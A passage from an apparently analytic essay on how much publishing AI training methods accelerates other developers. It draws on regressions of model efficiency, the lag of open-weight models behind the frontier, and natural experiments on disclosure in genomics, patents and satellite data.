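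A frontier developer would also have to check that Muon still works at its own scale. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* measured how the strengths in Σ change as models grow, using models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. A tenfold increase in size reduced the strengths by a factor of about 1.8 in most layers, but by as much as 9 in some of the last layers. The usual Newton–Schulz procedure can't bring very small strengths up to 1, so the paper predicts that it will fail in those last layers at frontier scale unless developers add more steps or tune it better. Kimi K2, with a trillion parameters, suggests that the problem is manageable, although its small matrices make it an easier case than some other designs.

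Leading companies have also published work that others use. Besides the transformer, Google researchers published an influential early version of mixture-of-experts in 2017, a design that several models in this section use. Leading companies also reveal some details when they release weights. Sirovatka and colleagues found from the files of xAI's Grok-1 and Grok-2 and the code for Google's early Gemma models that both companies scaled one part of the network the same way Trinity does. But these details are individual settings rather than full recipes, and the companies may use different settings in their best models.

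Better evidence would have to come from inside the companies. Cottier's interviews with researchers at DeepMind and Google show that they will sometimes discuss what influenced a project, at least a year or two later. An interviewer could ask when a company first tried Muon, whether it already had something similar, and how much training time the change saved. Without knowing whether the company already had something similar, we could not conclude from its use of Muon that publication had sped up its work.

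## Statistical estimates from the performance of many models

Leading companies rarely disclose which published methods they use, but outsiders can still test their models. Hundreds of models have public test scores and release dates, and at least a rough estimate of the computing used to train them. Researchers can use these data to estimate how much more efficient training became across the field. It is harder to work out how much of that gain came from publication.

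### A regression on 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions. To estimate a model's training compute *c*, the number of arithmetic operations in training, they multiplied its parameters by its training tokens and then by six. Their equation is

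ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)) = *β*₀ + *β* log₁₀ *c* + *δ* + *ν* + *ε*

where *y* is the share of correct answers, adjusted for guessing. The term *δ* is the same for all models released in the same period, so it captures improvements that developers had in common. The term *ν* belongs to a developer and *ε* to a single model. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. It suits test scores because they can't exceed 100 per cent, so each further point gets harder to gain near the top.

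The estimate of *β* is 0.789, which means that ten times as much compute would raise a score of 50 per cent to about 69. Between the first period (October 2022 to September 2023) and the last (July 2024 to March 2025), *δ* rose by 0.692. To express this rise as an amount of compute, Mertens and colleagues calculate

10^(0.692 / 0.789) ≈ 7.5

A developer in the first period would have needed 7.5 times as much compute to match the score of a similar model from the last period. The researchers call this shared algorithmic progress.

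The same conversion can be applied to developers and individual models. The most efficient developers got up to 61 times as much out of their compute as the small developers used as the baseline, while DeepSeek got only 2.3 times as much. Efficiency also varied within companies. After controlling for developer and release period, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th.

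### Compute at the frontier

The best model in the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, with an adjusted score of 30.2 per cent. The best in the last period was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6 per cent and used about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B. The next table divides the improvement among the terms of the equation.

| Source of the change | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 |
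| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 |
| Individual model | −1.3 |
| Total (the parts are rounded) | +2.5 |

More compute would have been enough to produce the whole improvement. Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier, based on figures of 77 per cent for Llama 2 and 88 per cent for GPT-4.5.

OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's compute, so the result depends on an outside guess. When the team removed all models whose compute was guessed this way, the best remaining model was DeepSeek-V3. Compute then contributed about twice as much as shared progress, compared with four times as much in the table. The components reported for this version don't add up to the change in score, so the ratio is approximate.

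Methods mattered much more for small models. The first model from a major developer to reach 15 per cent, in January 2023, used about 50 times as much compute as the smallest one to do so later, Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Shared progress and developer effects contributed about equally to this saving. But Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a larger model and training what remained to imitate the original. The compute figure for Minitron is only enough to train a model of its size on about 100 billion tokens, so it appears to leave out the compute used to train the larger model. At least part of the 50-fold saving therefore comes from starting with a good model.

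### How much of the shared progress came from publication

The factor of 7.5 may include progress that did not come from publication, because developers can end up using the same method without anyone publishing it. They can arrive at it independently, hire people who know it, or train their models on a better model's outputs. If most developers had started training on GPT-4's answers in 2023, their scores would have risen together, and the regression would count the rise as shared progress even if OpenAI had published nothing about its methods.

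Publication can also have effects that the factor of 7.5 leaves out. Microsoft was about 60 times as efficient as the small developers, and its Phi models are known for training heavily on synthetic text generated by other models. Microsoft described this approach in papers but kept the data private. If other companies read the papers but couldn't produce equally good text, the benefit of a partly public method would appear as Microsoft's own advantage.

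The statistical estimates count other effects of publication as effects of compute. Public software such as Megatron-LM helps developers run thousands of chips together, and GPT-3 led companies to conclude that larger models were worth paying for. Both led to larger training runs. The finding that compute explains most of the progress at the frontier therefore doesn't rule out a large role for publication in getting companies to use that compute.

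The 7.5 is also hard to interpret because the sample contains many modified versions of the same open-weight models. On the leaderboard that supplied most of the scores, 770 models derive from 211 base models, and each version is assigned the compute of its base. When a small developer switched from an older base model to a better one, its apparent efficiency improved even if its own methods hadn't changed. Some of the shared progress may therefore come from reusing weights, without any transfer of training knowledge.

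Applying the formula to the coefficients for smaller samples gives very different answers.

| Sample | Models | Shared progress, as a compute factor | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All developers | 809 | 7.5 | Yes |
| Major developers | 122 | 2.2 | No |
| Major developers, smaller models | 61 | 1.7 | No |
| Major developers, larger models | 61 | 51 | Yes |

The factor of 51 is probably at least partly an artefact. Many of the compute figures for large closed models are guesses, and random errors in them make compute look less useful than it is. The formula therefore overstates how much compute any rise in scores is equivalent to. In the full sample, all the shared progress occurs between the first and second periods and none between the second and third, which is hard to believe because developers kept publishing new methods. The statistical margins are wide enough to allow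 some progress between the second and third periods, but the figure of 7.5 is clearly rough.

### Other estimates of algorithmic progress

The first and last periods are about 19 months apart on average, so a factor of 7.5 comes to about 3.5 times a year. Other estimates range from 1.1 to 300 times a year, according to a review in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. The review's best guess was 10 times a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. This estimate includes the later stages of training, which most of the others largely leave out.

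Estimates differ partly because few models have reliable compute figures. Some researchers have also assumed that all companies are equally efficient at any one time, which Mertens and colleagues show to be badly wrong. According to the Epoch AI review, a critic calculated that this assumption could make one well-known estimate up to nine times too fast.

The review also suggests that most of the gain comes from better data, including synthetic text. If so, publication probably contributed less than the total gain would imply, because companies disclose little about their data. Public collections such as FineWeb are an important exception.

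Some methods also become more valuable with scale. In experiments the review cites, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM, an older architecture, in a training run of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient in one of 3 × 10¹⁶. So a developer with a large budget may gain more from a published architecture than the university group that published it. Mertens and colleagues looked for a similar pattern and found that the benefit of compute rose slightly over time, but the rise was not statistically significant.

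Estimates are highest for catching up, which means reaching an old score with less compute. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, an online essay, suggests that the compute needed might fall 60-fold a year. In the discussion of the essay, data for three capability levels gave a 16- to 26-fold fall. One commenter thought such figures overstated the improvement in methods, but that the usual estimate of threefold a year was too low. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* questions whether efficiency grows exponentially at all. It argues that much of the work optimises a particular combination of hardware and model size, and that such work can save only a limited amount of compute.

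### From efficiency to time

Suppose a method makes training *k* times as efficient, and developers don't have it because nobody published it. They can reach the same capability later, once they can afford *k* times as much compute. If compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, the delay *t* in years satisfies *gᵗ* = *k*, so

*t* = ln *k* / ln *g*

For *k* = 2 and *g* = 5, this gives 0.43 years, or about five months.

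The growth rate makes a large difference. The next table uses training compute estimates from Epoch AI's May 2026 data. The figures for GPT-5 and for Grok 4, xAI's July 2025 model, are speculative.

| Basis for the growth rate | *g* | Delay if *k* = 2 | Delay if *k* = 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 5 | 5 months | 15 months |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) to Grok 4 (July 2025) | 3.9 | 6 months | 18 months |
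| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) to DeepSeek-V4-Pro (April 2026) | 2.25 | 10 months | 30 months |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 (August 2025) | 1.6 | 18 months | 51 months |

An efficiency gain saves more time when compute grows slowly, because it would then take longer to get the same benefit from more chips. Spending figures also suggest slower growth than in the first row. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the capital spending of the largest cloud companies quadrupled between GPT-4's release and mid-2026. Spending therefore grew about 1.6 times a year, although the compute these companies own grew faster because a dollar now buys more of it.

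None of these rates is clearly right. Grok 4 used almost eight times as much compute as GPT-5 but scored slightly lower on Epoch AI's index, so the largest training run is a poor guide to the best model. Much of the recent progress also comes from reinforcement learning and from letting models reason for longer, which the formula doesn't cover well.

The formula also assumes that only more compute can make up the loss. If other methods keep improving efficiency by a factor of *a* each year, the delay is ln *k* / ln(*ga*). With *g* = 3.9 and *a* = 3, losing a factor of two causes a delay of just over three months instead of six. Losing Muon, which according to Moonshot AI halved the compute needed for training, would mean *k* = 2 if nothing could replace it. If developers could have used a substitute that cut compute by 35 per cent, as in the earlier comparison with Apertus, *k* would be only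 65/50 = 1.3. The delay would then be a little over two months at *g* = 3.9, even with no other improvements.

A long-term policy of secrecy differs because the delay keeps growing. For example, suppose compute grows fourfold each year and better methods add a factor of three, so effective compute grows twelvefold. If secrecy reduced the factor from methods to two, effective compute would grow only eightfold. Progress that would have taken one year would then take 2.3 months longer, and progress that would have taken three years would take about seven months longer.

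The table's 18-month delay for *k* = 7.5 applies if publication produced all the shared progress between 2023 and early 2025 and developers would have found no replacement for any of it. If publication produced a quarter of that progress (on a logarithmic scale), the delay would be about four and a half months. Nobody has measured publication's share. A delay of several months is plausible for all published methods together, but the regression can't confirm it, and a single release would usually account for much less.

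### How far open-weight models lag

Another common statistic is the lag between the best closed model and the best open-weight one. Epoch AI measures it with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the lag had averaged 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The lag varied widely between models. DeepSeek-V2 caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months, while Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model when Meta released it in July 2024.

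In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight model had lagged the best model in the world by an average of four months since January. For each day, its researchers took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, they counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of simulated reruns of the data. When they instead required the open model's score to be higher, the average lag was six months.

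The lag is often longer for particular skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reached that estimate for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Earlier that year, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the previous version, GLM-5.2, matched a closed model from four months earlier on short cyber tasks and one from seven months earlier on longer ones.

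| Measurement | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability, 2023 to 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber tasks | 6 to 7 months |

Mozilla estimated a lag of 4.4 months from METR's measurements of task length, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (2026). The most recent figures are from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind on 3 December 2026.

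These figures may be too low. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, whose questions developers can't see in advance. A likely reason is that open-weight developers tune their models more heavily to public tests. Developers of closed models may also hold back their best models, which would hide part of their lead.

It is unclear whether the lag is growing. Epoch AI's average rose from three months to four, well within the margin of error. AISI's range for cyber tasks fell from 6–10 months for earlier open-weight models to 4–7 months for GLM-5.2. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* (2026) describes a cycle in which a leading company pulls ahead with a new advance, then others work out the method and catch up. By its measure, the time open models take to catch up has halved with each generation.

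### Why the lag doesn't measure the speed-up

Suppose published methods make the best closed model and the best open-weight model each arrive six months earlier. A four-month lag between them would still be four months, so the lag can't be used to measure the speed-up. The lag would change only if publication helped one side more than the other.

Changes in disclosure also don't match changes in the lag. Although GPT-3's hyperparameters were public, the first open reproduction took about two years. OpenAI has disclosed much less since, yet open-weight developers now trail the leaders by only a few months. Disclosure may still help, since other changes could explain the shorter lag. The followers of 2026 have far more money and experience than those of 2020, and they also learn from each other's papers.

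The lag also depends on when companies decide to release weights. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026), a Japanese article on an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, reports that the delay between announcing a model and releasing its weights is getting longer, increasingly for commercial reasons. Meta released Llama 2's weights on the day it announced the model, but released Llama 3.1's 96 days after announcing it. Longer delays would increase the measured lag even if developers were learning as fast as before.

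Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. If compute grows 3.9-fold each year and nothing else differs, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute should be about 20 months behind. The actual lag is about four months, so the followers must be making up most of the difference in ways other than compute.

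Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 150 for GPT-5 five and a half months earlier, with about one eleventh of GPT-5's estimated training compute. Moonshot relied partly on public methods, including Muon and designs based on DeepSeek's. Publication may therefore explain some of this efficiency, but distillation is a strong alternative explanation.

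Distillation lets a company benefit from a competitor's work without learning how the competitor did it. *Keeping up with the GPTs* tentatively estimates that distillation can reduce the compute needed for broad capability several-fold. A company with a tenth of the leader's compute that is four months behind would have to be about four to six times as efficient as the leader, depending on how fast methods improve. Distillation alone could provide most or even all of that efficiency advantage. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens this way, while about 4 billion are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1.

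Distillation has limits, however. The smallest model that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9 per cent on AIME, compared with 72.6 per cent for the 32-billion version. Distilled models may also do well on the tests their developers had in mind and worse elsewhere, so some of the apparent efficiency may not be real. A company that wants strong reasoning across many kinds of task probably still needs to do its own reinforcement learning, and published recipes help with that.

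Researchers who change jobs also take knowledge with them. They move between leaders and followers in both directions, but the leaders can pay more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for China's lower cost of living. The leaders can also use what the followers publish. *Keeping up with the GPTs* therefore doubts that copying others' innovations helps companies with little compute much more than it helps the leaders. It adds that MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. Published methods evidently haven't removed those companies' need to do their own research.

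### Fully open models

Every fully open model is also open-weight, so the best fully open model must be at least as far behind the closed frontier as the best open-weight one, and is probably much further behind. Epoch AI's October 2025 data include Ai2's OLMo 2 13B but no index score for it.

By a rough estimate, Olmo 3 (November 2025) came a year or more after the first closed model of similar capability. In Ai2's own tests, Olmo 3 came close to open-weight models of its size, including Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, which was released about seven months earlier, in April 2025. Alibaba's much larger Qwen 3 model, from the same month, scored 135.5 in the October 2025 edition of Epoch AI's index, slightly below the 136.8 of OpenAI's o1-mini, a closed model released in September 2024. If the larger Qwen model was at least as capable as the smaller one, a closed model reached Olmo 3's level about 14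 months before Ai2 did. The scores are uncertain by several points, so the gap can't be estimated to the month.

Much of this lag comes from size and compute. By the formula Mertens and colleagues use, the main training run of Olmo 3 took about 10²⁴ operations, roughly one sixtieth of the estimate for GPT-5. Apertus used about a tenth as much compute as GPT-5. In the regression, 60 times as much compute raises a score of 50 per cent to about 80, a difference that does not depend on whether Ai2 publishes its recipe.

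## Natural experiments on disclosure in other sciences

Test scores of finished models can't separate the effect of publication from the other ways methods spread. Economists who study other fields have had more success with natural experiments, in which an outside event changes who can use one piece of knowledge while access to similar knowledge stays the same. If later work grows faster where access improved, better access is the likely reason.

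### Comparing two changes

Suppose a company that is closing down makes its archive of battery research public, while a similar company keeps its archive private. The figures below are invented and show how many papers outsiders publish each year on each company's type of battery.

| Archive | Papers a year before | Papers a year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | 20 | 36 | +16 |
| Kept shut | 15 | 21 | +6 |

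The opening can't take credit for all 16 extra papers, because interest in batteries was growing anyway. The company with the closed archive shows roughly how much, so its growth is subtracted:

(36 − 20) − (21 − 15) = 10 papers a year

This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both types of battery would have gained the same number of papers if neither archive had opened. If they would instead have grown by the same percentage, the first type would have reached 28 papers without the opening, so the opening added only eight. Researchers usually check whether the two groups moved in parallel before the event, but they also need to know why the event happened. If a company opened its archive because its batteries were becoming popular, openness would look more effective than it was.

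### Restrictions on genes and mice

The Human Genome Project, a public effort, made every gene it sequenced freely available. Celera, a private company, published its own incomplete draft of the genome in 2001, and by 2003 the public project had sequenced all the genes in that draft too. Until then, anyone could look at Celera's data, and academics could use them for non-commercial research. But users couldn't pass the data on, and companies had to negotiate a licence to sell products based on them.

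Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, compared the genes that only Celera had sequenced with others sequenced in the same year.

| | Celera's genes | Other genes sequenced in 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of genes | 1,682 | 2,851 |
| Average publications, 2001–2009 | 1.24 | 2.12 |
| Share with at least a tentative link to a trait or disease | 40% | 56% |
| Share used in a diagnostic test by 2009 | 3.0% | 5.4% |

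Part of the gap arose because the public project had deliberately sequenced some medically important genes early, so the genes left to Celera were less promising on average. When Williams adjusted for how many papers had appeared on each gene before 2001, the gap in publications shrank from 0.88 to 0.33, but the gap in links to traits hardly changed. She estimates the overall loss of later research and products at 20 to 30 per cent.

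Her last test avoids most of this problem by comparing Celera's genes with each other. The public project re-sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and earlier publications don't predict which genes came first. The two groups soon had similar numbers of publications per year. But fewer links to traits were known for the genes freed in 2003, and Williams could not reject the hypothesis that one more year of restrictions set research back by one year. This is unusually close to measuring how much earlier access would have sped up research. A year's delay in access shouldn't set research back by more than a year if researchers can do the same work later, so the estimate is about as large as it could be. However, the test doesn't rule out a somewhat smaller setback.

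Williams suggests that the restrictions mattered so much, even though academics could use the data, partly because the terms were unclear. One scientist didn't know whether she could share the data with her own graduate students. Companies may also have hesitated to seek a licence because they would have had to reveal their idea to Celera, which could then have developed the product itself. An ambiguous licence on an AI model with downloadable weights could discourage people in the same way, but Celera's case is less informative about a training method that outsiders can't see at all.

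Researchers may also have switched from Celera's genes to others, which would make the loss to science as a whole smaller than the gap. In the battery example, suppose the opening led to seven more papers a year on the first type of battery, but three of them came from people who had stopped working on the second type, so the second type lost three. The method would still give an estimate of ten, the sum of the gain and the loss, although the field gained only four papers a year.

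Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016), in *Of Mice and Academics*, studied restrictions on genetically engineered mice. In the late 1990s, US National Institutes of Health agreements made certain mice cheaper and easier for academics to use. They linked mice to the papers that first described them, and compared later research on the affected mice with research on others. Research on the affected mice increased significantly, mostly because scientists explored a wider range of questions. According to Williams, a 2008 draft put the rise in citations at 20 to 40 per cent.

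These two cases suggest different effects of openness on incentives, which were Bostrom's main doubt about a general rule. The published version of the mouse study found no fall in the number of new engineered mice. But after Celera entered the race in 1998, the public project moved its target for finishing the genome from 2005 to 2003, and many observers credited Celera. If they were right, the prospect of selling restricted data brought completion of the whole genome forward by up to two years, a benefit that a comparison between genes can't detect.

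### Patents that inventors could not read

Celera's restrictions limited what people could do with information they could see. Two studies of patents are closer to the case of a developer that keeps its methods secret.

Before the internet, inventors outside Washington who wanted to search the full text of American patents had to visit one of a few designated libraries. In *Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation*, Furman, Nagler and Watzinger (2021) examined 45 libraries designated between 1975 and 1997. They compared patenting within 15 miles of each one with patenting around 267 similar libraries, mostly in the same states, that already held other government documents. In the five years after a library was designated, local inventors filed about 3.2 more patents a year per 100,000 people relative to the comparison areas, an increase of 18 per cent. Other comparison groups gave increases of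 between 8 and 20 per cent. The effect was small and uncertain beyond 15 miles and absent beyond 50.

Libraries had to apply to join, but applications prompted by a coming boom in local industry seem unlikely to explain the result. Honolulu and Big Rapids, Michigan, got patent libraries before San Francisco did, and some librarians said that one attraction was the annual training in Washington. Patenting near the new libraries also did not rise unusually before they opened.

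Inventors seem to have gained mainly by learning what people elsewhere already knew. More than half of the additional patents contained a word that was new to the region but already in use in other American patents. Patents containing words new to all American patenting did not increase. New vocabulary is a crude sign of originality, since a valuable invention can combine familiar things, and the additional patents were cited about as often as earlier ones. Still, the results suggest that access can help a region catch up and become much more inventive without doing much to advance the frontier.

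The effect was also largest in chemistry, where a patent often gives the exact structure of a molecule. In a survey that Furman and colleagues cite, inventors said that reading patents saved them an average of 25 hours in chemistry, compared with three in electrical engineering. A vague technical report on an AI model may likewise save its readers very little time.

During the Second World War, the US Patent Office ordered applicants to keep more than 11,000 inventions secret, including work on radar and synthetic rubber. It lifted nearly all the remaining orders on 30 November 1945. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) used this date to study how secrecy affected later inventions, by comparing inventions that stayed secret for different lengths of time. An application from 1940 could be secret for five years, while one from mid-1945 was secret for only a few months. Comparing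 secret patents with others would have been misleading, because officials chose important inventions to keep secret, and these eventually received more than one and a half times as many citations as typical patents.

In the full sample, longer secrecy had no detectable effect on whether later patents cited an invention, but it did among firms without contracts from the government's wartime research office. After adjusting for the citation rates of similar patents from each year, these firms' secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to be cited than their secret patents from 1940. Contractors could ask for permission to share a secret invention with military suppliers, which may be why their patents show no such pattern.

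Gross also found that the missing citations were from patents filed three to four years after the original, and that the gap faded in later patents. Secrecy therefore seems to have prevented follow-on inventions in those years without causing inventors to forget the originals. The evidence is imperfect because American patents listed no citations before 1947, so some early follow-on work is missing from the data.

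Besides hiding information, the orders withheld patent rights and could keep products off the market. Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for terms that first appeared in wartime patents. Almost none of the terms from secret patents were in the 1944 and 1946 editions, compared with about a tenth of the terms from other patents, but by 1949 there was no significant difference. An AI company that keeps its methods secret can still sell its model, and its customers can still tell others how good it is. Its secrecy should therefore do less damage than a wartime order, which also kept people from learning that something was possible.

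### Newcomers and incumbents

Gold exploration offers the clearest comparison between newcomers and established firms. From the 1970s, images of the Earth's surface from NASA's Landsat satellites helped geologists decide where to look for gold. Clouds and technical failures, neither related to gold, left some regions without usable images for longer than others. Nagaraj (2015), in *The Private Impact of Public Maps*, used these gaps to estimate what the images contributed. A later version of the study, *The Private Impact of Public Data*, reports that significant discoveries nearly doubled after a region was mapped, and that newcomers' market share rose from about 10 to 25 per cent.

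If those shares refer to discoveries, both groups gained. For every 100 discoveries without the images, newcomers would have made 10 and established firms 90. With the images, there would have been almost 200, about 50 by newcomers and about 150 by established firms. Newcomers had the larger percentage increase, but established firms gained more discoveries, about 60 compared with about 40.

The patent libraries also helped both groups, though the effect on established firms is less certain. The table shows the additional patents per year per 100,000 people. The last column is a stricter test that uses regions that got a patent library later as the comparison.

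| Firms | Compared with similar libraries | Compared with future patent libraries |
|---|---|---|
| Young (first patent under three years before the opening) | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Older | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Small (20 patents or fewer before the opening) | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Large | 1.5 | 0.6 |

In the stricter test, only the gains of young and small firms are statistically distinguishable from zero. Large firms could presumably send someone to Washington or pay a patent agent, so they learned less from a local library. But a single patent could still be very profitable for a large firm. By 1980 the drug company Pfizer had tested more than 2,000 compounds in search of a better antibiotic and was close to giving up. Then its chemists, reading at the Patent Office, came across a Yugoslavian firm's patent on such an antibiotic. Pfizer applied for a patent on a modified version only six months after the original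 patent was published, and the resulting drug, Zithromax, reached annual sales of $2 billion.

Other evidence also suggests that openness matters most to newcomers and groups with few resources. The agreements on mice encouraged new researchers to enter the field. *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science*, by Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan, reports that scientists with fewer resources benefited most when Landsat data became easier to get. Wartime secrecy harmed small firms most. Those with many secret inventions were more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960.

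Williams compared genes rather than researchers, so her results can't show who gained, but Celera's prices give some indication. Drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year for full access to data they knew would be free by 2003. Evidently some large firms thought a head start of two years or less was worth that much, and small firms could not have afforded it.

### How far the results apply to AI

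All these studies found that better access led to more follow-on work, at least for some groups. Their typical effects, between about 10 and 40 per cent, don't translate directly into months saved. If a release raised a field's output by 18 per cent, as the patent libraries did, and each piece of work contributed equally to the next model, a year's progress would take about ten months. But the extra work might be mostly variations on existing models, which would hardly affect the date of the next one. That possibility is worth taking seriously because the patent libraries didn't lead to more patents with entirely new words.

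In most of these cases, lack of access was also a larger part of the problem than it is in AI. A laboratory that could study one mouse could usually study another, so it could begin once it had permission, whereas a group with a recipe for a large language model still needs thousands of chips. Gold exploration is a better parallel because drilling is expensive too. Public images still helped newcomers, perhaps by showing firms where not to drill. AI developers can similarly use published test results to decide which expensive experiments to skip. I expect the results from other sciences to be a better guide to research on small models than to the training of large ones.

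AI developers also find substitutes quickly, which limits how much time any release can save. DeepSeek matched o1 in about four months without a published recipe. By comparison, Celera's genes stayed restricted until the public project sequenced them one or two years later, and researchers could not replace a cloud-covered satellite image by reasoning.

Other differences suggest a larger effect in AI. Someone who reads a patent must still build the invention, while someone who downloads training code can run it the same day. AI developers also replace their models so often that a delay of a few months can last most of a model's useful life. The effect of publication on AI could be larger or smaller than in these fields, and only a study of AI releases could show which.

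### A natural experiment on model releases

Habibi found that research activity rose after Meta released LLaMA. This finding concerns AI directly, but it is hard to interpret as a natural experiment because Meta chose the release date, and ChatGPT, released only three months earlier, was already drawing people to language models. A better study would need a release date unrelated to the state of the field and a comparable method that stayed unpublished.

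Leaks meet the first condition better than planned releases do. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began offering LLaMA's weights to approved researchers, someone posted them publicly online. But the leak contained weights rather than training data, and it reached all groups at once, which leaves no obvious comparison group. A conference that began requiring code from a fixed date would be more useful. Researchers could compare how quickly others built on its papers before and after the rule, and use a similar conference without the rule to account for the field's growth. The study would also have to check whether the mix of papers had changed, because authors who wanted to keep their code secret might move to the other conference.

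The second condition is harder to meet because outsiders don't know which methods a company is withholding. Gross could identify secret inventions only because government archives had kept lists of them. An AI company would have to open similar records showing when it finished each method. If a merger or a new law, for example, then led the company to end an embargo on all its papers on one day, some methods would have been secret for five months and others for one. Researchers could compare these methods much as Gross compared patents from 1940 and 1945.

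Such a study should record when each group reached a fixed level of performance, since a count of later papers wouldn't give the months saved. It should also include groups that never got there, as Raff did with the papers he failed to reproduce. The number of groups would be a serious obstacle. Suppose the length of a reproduction project has a standard deviation of six months and a release saves two months. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the saving at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a simple comparison needs

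*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (6 / 2)² ≈ 141

projects with the release and as many without it. Cottier found only nine models to study in the case of GPT-3. Hundreds of groups train small models, so a study of those is feasible, and a release that saved six months instead of two would require only about 16 projects on each side. For the largest models, there may never be enough developers for this kind of comparison, and interviews and internal records would have to take its place.
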